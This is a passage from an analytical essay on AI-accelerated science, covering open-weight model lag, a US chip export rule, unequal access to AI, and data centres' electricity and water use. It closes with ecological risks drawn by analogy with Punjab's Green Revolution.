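General-purpose models cost far more to train, yet open-weight versions have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in some fields, including cybersecurity, where it is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models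 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and converts that lag into a difference in the length of task they can complete. By its estimate, the length closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If a closed model can do a job that takes a person 12 hours, an open one can do a job that takes about seven.

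A four-month gap between models can decide who proves a theorem first, but a plant breeder loses little by using the older model. These figures cover only models that people outside the companies can test, so the real gap would be wider if a company kept a stronger system for its own research.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, found that none of 16 notable open model releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Users with the necessary chips can run and adapt these models but can't rebuild them, like a farmer who has good seed but doesn't know which plants the breeder crossed.

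### The American chip rule of November 2026

American law still applies to advanced chips after they go abroad, so counting the data centres in each country gives a misleading picture of who controls computing power. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports, took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends that control to what the chips' owners do with them.

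*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires suppliers to get an American licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of processing performance, which is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022.

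The rule can also apply when a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose starts serving such a company. The country that exports the chips can therefore control who uses their computing power as well as who buys them. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing limits by renting computing power in third countries.

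Some of those third countries now face controls too. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Qualifying recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A supplier could send chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Brazil without a licence, but would need one to sell the same chips to a Brazilian university. Even if BIS grants licences freely, the rule makes it easier for these countries to rent computing power from American companies than to own it.

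American policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips, in May the new one announced that it would not enforce the system, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. A ministry that wants to build a research computing centre has to plan further ahead than these policies have lasted.

The rule may be justified on security grounds, but it shows that access to computing power depends on decisions in Washington. India faced a similar risk with fertiliser, though it could make most of its own urea and found new suppliers during the Iran war. A shortage of chips is less urgent than one of fertiliser, because chips keep working for years and farmers need fertiliser every season. But it is harder to overcome, because few countries can make advanced chips.

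The rule may also affect people it does not mention, because researchers in many countries use free models from Chinese companies. If those companies have less computing power, they may release new models more slowly, and a laboratory in Kenya could fall further behind.

### How access to AI differs from access to seeds

Farmers could save and replant IR8, but the strongest AI models belong to companies that charge per use or per month. The comparison changes if it includes open-weight models and the discoveries themselves.

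| | High-yield seed | Closed AI model | Open-weight model | Published proof or protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of continued use | Some of the last harvest | A fee to the company | Chips and electricity | Nothing |
| What else people need | Water, fertiliser and land | An internet connection | Skilled staff | Someone who understands it |
| If the supplier stops | Farmers keep planting what they have | Work that relies on it stops | Users keep the old version | Users keep it |
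| Can others improve it? | Yes, by breeding | Only as far as the company allows | Yes, but they can't rebuild it | Yes |

A published proof is even easier to share than seed, because nobody has to grow it, transport it or keep it dry. This ease of sharing is the optimists' best reply to worries about who owns the AI models.

However, the people who control the model choose which questions it works on, as the donors and breeders behind IRRI chose which crops to improve. They can also decide not to publish the results. IRRI gave away its breeding methods as well as its seeds, so countries could breed varieties that could withstand local pests and floods, whereas people who receive only a model's results can't use it to pursue further questions.

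### Who can turn discoveries into products

Farmers could turn seed into food themselves, but patients need a company to turn a protein structure into a drug. The company has to find a molecule that acts on the protein, test it in people, win approval and manufacture it. It can patent the drug even if it started from a free prediction of the protein's structure.

AI may make those later steps more valuable to whoever controls them. Suppose hospitals can run trials of 100 new drugs a year and researchers find 120 worth testing. If AI raises the number worth testing to 1,000, hospitals can still test only 100. Patients benefit because companies can choose the best candidates, but there are now ten candidates for every trial, so the organisations that run trials can charge more. Similarly, good farmland was scarce, and its price rose after the new seeds arrived. Countries with few trial centres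 or drug factories would gain mainly as customers, and only if they could afford the price.

Some uses of AI avoid most of these steps. Mozilla describes a model that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava by pointing a phone at a leaf. It runs on the phone without a signal, so nobody can switch it off from abroad. The model is the closest parallel to IR8, though farmers still need a phone and some way to treat or replace the diseased plants.

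AlphaFold's user numbers are weak evidence of whether such benefits reach the poorest countries, because its "low- and middle-income" group includes India and Brazil. Better evidence would include how many AI-designed drugs target diseases such as malaria, how long each approved drug takes to reach clinics in low-income countries compared with earlier drugs, and how often scientists in those countries lead the research.

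The cassava tool would be easier to test. Researchers could give it to farmers in randomly chosen villages and compare harvests there with those in other villages over several years. If the tool saved a lot of cassava, the price might fall, so researchers would also need to track the incomes of farmers who sell cassava but don't own a suitable phone.

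## Energy, water and the ecological effects of what AI discovers

AI-accelerated science harms the environment partly through data centres, which use electricity and often water for cooling. The models that prove theorems need data centres, although the model that recognises diseased cassava runs on a phone. More harm can come later, if people make, plant or mine something on a large scale because AI discovered it. The public argument is mostly about data centres, but in the Green Revolution most of the damage came from using the new seeds, not from breeding them.

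### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the total at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and attributes about a third of that total to centres built for AI. Data centres use over 20 per cent of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

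*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and could use 11.8 per cent by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a forecast for 2026 by the consultancy Gartner. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much power it would take to run every AI chip sold as of 2025.

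| What | Amount | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | IEA estimate |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | IEA estimate |
| All data centres, 2026 | 565 TWh | Gartner forecast |
| All data centres, 2030 | 950 TWh | IEA forecast |
| American data centres, 2024 | 192 TWh | Model based on equipment sales |
| American data centres, 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | Forecast from the same model |
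| All AI chips sold as of 2025 | 30 gigawatts | Chips sold × rated power × 2.5 for cooling and other equipment |

A constant draw of 30 gigawatts would use 263 TWh in a year, well above the 155 TWh in the second row. The two figures are compatible because chips don't always run at full power, and many of those sold in 2025 ran for only part of the year.

All of these totals are estimates rather than sums of meter readings. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of machines sold by the power each one probably draws, and they lowered their estimates for past years partly because reported chip sales turned out to be smaller. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA's 2025 study applied the same American method to the whole world, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Their 2030 forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because if both were right, the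 American share of the world total would rise from a little under half in 2024 to about two-thirds.

Data centres' carbon emissions depend on how power companies generate their electricity. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres caused 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, about as much as Argentina (reported in Jamaica Gleaner, *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres*, 2026). The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity.

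### Why nobody knows science's share

People can use the same chip to write an advertisement and, a second later, to help a chemist. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) can't even separate the electricity used for AI from that used for video streaming and cloud storage in individual countries. AI companies could estimate how much of their computing goes to scientists, but they rarely publish detailed energy figures.

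Better records would not completely solve the problem, because scientists share models with other users. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 0.31 TWh of electricity. If scientists made 2 per cent of the requests to the model, one could attribute 2 per cent of that electricity, or 0.0062 TWh, to science. But if xAI would have trained the model anyway, science added only the electricity for its own requests. Science's share would be larger if a company trained a model mainly for research.

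### Could a discovery repay the electricity?

Even if all the electricity used to train Grok 4 were attributed to science, one useful discovery could easily save as much. The world generates about 31,800 TWh of electricity a year, so an invention that reduced this by 0.001 per cent for one year would save 0.32 TWh.

Running a model for one project takes far less electricity than training it. The IEA estimates that a request to an AI agent that reasons through a problem uses about 50 watt-hours. If a team of 950 agents made 10,000 such requests each, it would use 475 megawatt-hours, about as much as 77 people in the European Union use in a year. Newer models may use more or less. The IEA says the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep giving AI tasks that need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question.

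Judging AI by its best discovery is too generous, because most research finds nothing that saves energy. But it would be too strict to require scientific discoveries to save as much electricity every year as AI-focused data centres used in 2025, about 0.5 per cent of the world's total, since most of that computing had nothing to do with science.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh. It forecasts that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, so the possible saving is nearly eight times as large. But the saving depends on companies overcoming a shortage of digital skills and poor access to data, while the data centres are already running. The IEA also expects the economic growth that AI brings to raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The 13 exajoules are about 3 per cent of the energy people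 use, so this rebound could cancel from a third of the saving to all of it.

These savings come mostly from running factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently. A new battery or a better way of making fertiliser could save much more, but nobody can forecast an invention's savings before it exists.

### Water is a local problem

American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons (64 billion litres) of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). Power stations also use water to generate the centres' electricity. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici's estimate that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres a year, roughly three-quarters of it through power generation.

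That is 0.3 cubic kilometres. By the official figures given earlier, people in Punjab extract 7.6 cubic kilometres more groundwater each year than is replaced. That excess is 25 times the total water use of these data centres.

A single data centre can still strain a town's water supply. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collected figures for 65 sites, mostly from company reports. The typical site consumed about 120 million litres a year (water that evaporated or otherwise did not return to its source), and the largest consumed 3.8 billion litres. The flooded rice field in the earlier example lost 90 cm of water over a season, or 9 million litres per hectare. The typical data centre therefore consumes as much water in a year as 13 or 14 hectares of rice do in a season, and the largest consumes as much as about 425 hectares.

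Most of these sites use drinking water, and they need the most in hot weather, when other users do too. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis which found that two-thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. They conclude that companies give water little weight when choosing a site.

Gaster (2026) replies in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* that new cooling systems use almost no water and cost only a little more. But cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 100 litres for cooling and its power station uses 300. If waterless cooling raises the data centre's electricity use by 15 per cent, the power station will use 345 litres, so the total falls from 400 to 345. The overall saving is small, but it could help a dry town a lot if the power station is somewhere wetter. Also using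 wind or solar power would eliminate almost all the water use.

### The November votes and the companies' promises

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and all but one went against the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 limits or statements of opposition that passed, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or supported data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review such developments more closely.

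Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that people opposed data centres for reasons including water, noise, land and pressure on the electricity grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger about electricity bills and pollution. The places that held votes were probably those where people already objected, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. But opposition in Ohio goes beyond a few towns, since 71 per cent of Ohioans polled in October favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

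Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI had already signed a voluntary pledge on electricity prices in March, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades the centres need. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which 23 state governors joined in July, does not mention water or emissions.

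In *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026), the economist Severin Borenstein explains why a company can pay its own electricity bill and still raise everyone else's. Suppose a region's customers buy 100 million megawatt-hours a year at $50 each. New data centres buy another 5 million and push the price up to $55. The data centres pay $275 million, the full price of their power, but the other customers now pay an extra $500 million, which goes to the owners of power stations. Borenstein notes that governments don't usually make new buyers compensate existing ones for this.

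New power stations can prevent the price rise if they open in time, so the promise to add supply matters more than the promise to pay. Anthropic, which was not among the seven, has said it will also estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the increase until new supply is ready. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* applies this commitment to data centres the company develops with partners. For those it rents, the company is only "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices.

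Other electricity customers in seven states are covering $4.4 billion of grid upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Jacobs (2026) argues in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* that no single politician or regulator can keep all such costs off household bills. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September to limit these cost shifts, but analysts thought the Senate was unlikely to act before the elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Where a grid has spare capacity, however, the IEA explains that a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs.

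### When discovery speeds up and monitoring does not

A product that is safe for each user can do great harm once millions of people use it. Chemists developed the refrigerants called CFCs in the late 1920s because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe ozone loss over Antarctica. They could detect it because they had measured ozone at the same station since the 1950s.

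The danger from faster discovery depends on how long such detective work takes. Suppose manufacturers bring *r* new substances into wide use each year, and it takes *d* years to find out what each one does to the environment. At any time,

substances in wide use with unknown effects = *r* × *d*.

If 20 new substances come into use each year and their effects take ten years to detect, people are exposed to 200 substances whose effects are still unknown. If AI raises the rate to 200 a year and better monitoring halves the delay, that total still rises fivefold, to 1,000. To keep it at 200, scientists would have to detect the effects within one year. This may be impossible for a chemical that builds up slowly in soil, however good the software is.

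Optimists reply that AI can also find harmful substances before anyone sells them. Amodei expects it to predict whether a drug is toxic, and the same methods could screen pesticides and plastics. If 5 per cent of new substances are harmful, the original 200 would include 10 harmful ones and the 1,000 would include 50. A screening test that stopped 80 per cent of the harmful substances would reduce the 50 to 10. AI can also search satellite images for signs of damage and help invent cleaner replacements. Faster discovery could make the environment safer overall if the screening is good enough and manufacturers have to use it.

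As with drugs, discoveries can multiply much faster than products, because factories and field trials take time. These delays are frustrating when the product is a cure, but they give scientists time to look for harm.

Screening works less well when the harm comes from how widely a discovery is used. Suppose AI finds a cheap way to extract lithium from salty groundwater that was previously not worth pumping. The process may be clean at every site but still drain water from many more places. Similarly, a wheat that grows on dry land could be safe to eat but lead farmers to plough up grassland. As with IR8 and groundwater, no test of the product itself would reveal these harms.

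Funding is likely to go to discovery before monitoring, because a company can sell a new material but few customers will pay for twenty years of measurements in a river. Amodei himself cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He raises it about AI, but it applies at least as strongly to chemicals, because a company can withdraw an AI model in a day but nobody can recall a chemical that has soaked into an aquifer.

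### Which of Punjab's conditions recur

| Condition in Punjab | Data centres | Products that AI discovers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared resource with no price | Partly: companies pay for power, but often not for emissions or local water scarcity | Likely where a product makes it cheaper to extract or pollute something |
| A subsidy | Tax breaks, and in some places cheaper water for large users | Unknown |
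| A lobby | Yes, but with few local voters | Likely once an industry depends on the product |
| Slow measurement | Meters exist, but companies publish little | Often nobody measures until someone suspects harm |

The most important difference between Punjab's pumps and data centres is the price of electricity. Punjabi farmers paid nothing for an extra hour of pumping, but a data centre's owner normally pays for each extra hour of computing and so has a reason not to waste power. Tax breaks make data centres cheaper to build, but they don't make the electricity free.

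Water is closer to the Punjabi case. Some American water systems charge a flat fee however much a customer uses, and others charge large users less per gallon. It is hard to find out which data centres benefit, because the Congressional Research Service reports that their contracts with towns may limit what either side can disclose. University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* ranks data centres among the least transparent industrial users of water. Still, better information would be much easier to get than it was in Punjab, where most pumps had no meter. Utilities already measure how much power and water they sell to each data centre, so a government could require them to publish the figures.

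The politics also differ. Punjab's farmers were numerous enough to defend free electricity at the polls, whereas a data centre's owners have money but hardly any votes in the nearby town. The November results suggest that local voters can stop a project before it is built, although the company may then move somewhere with less water or weaker rules.

A new material or crop could repeat the Punjabi pattern more closely. Nobody votes on it in advance, and its users may be spread across the world. If people discover after ten years that it is harmful, millions may already depend on it for their income, as Punjab's farmers came to depend on rice.
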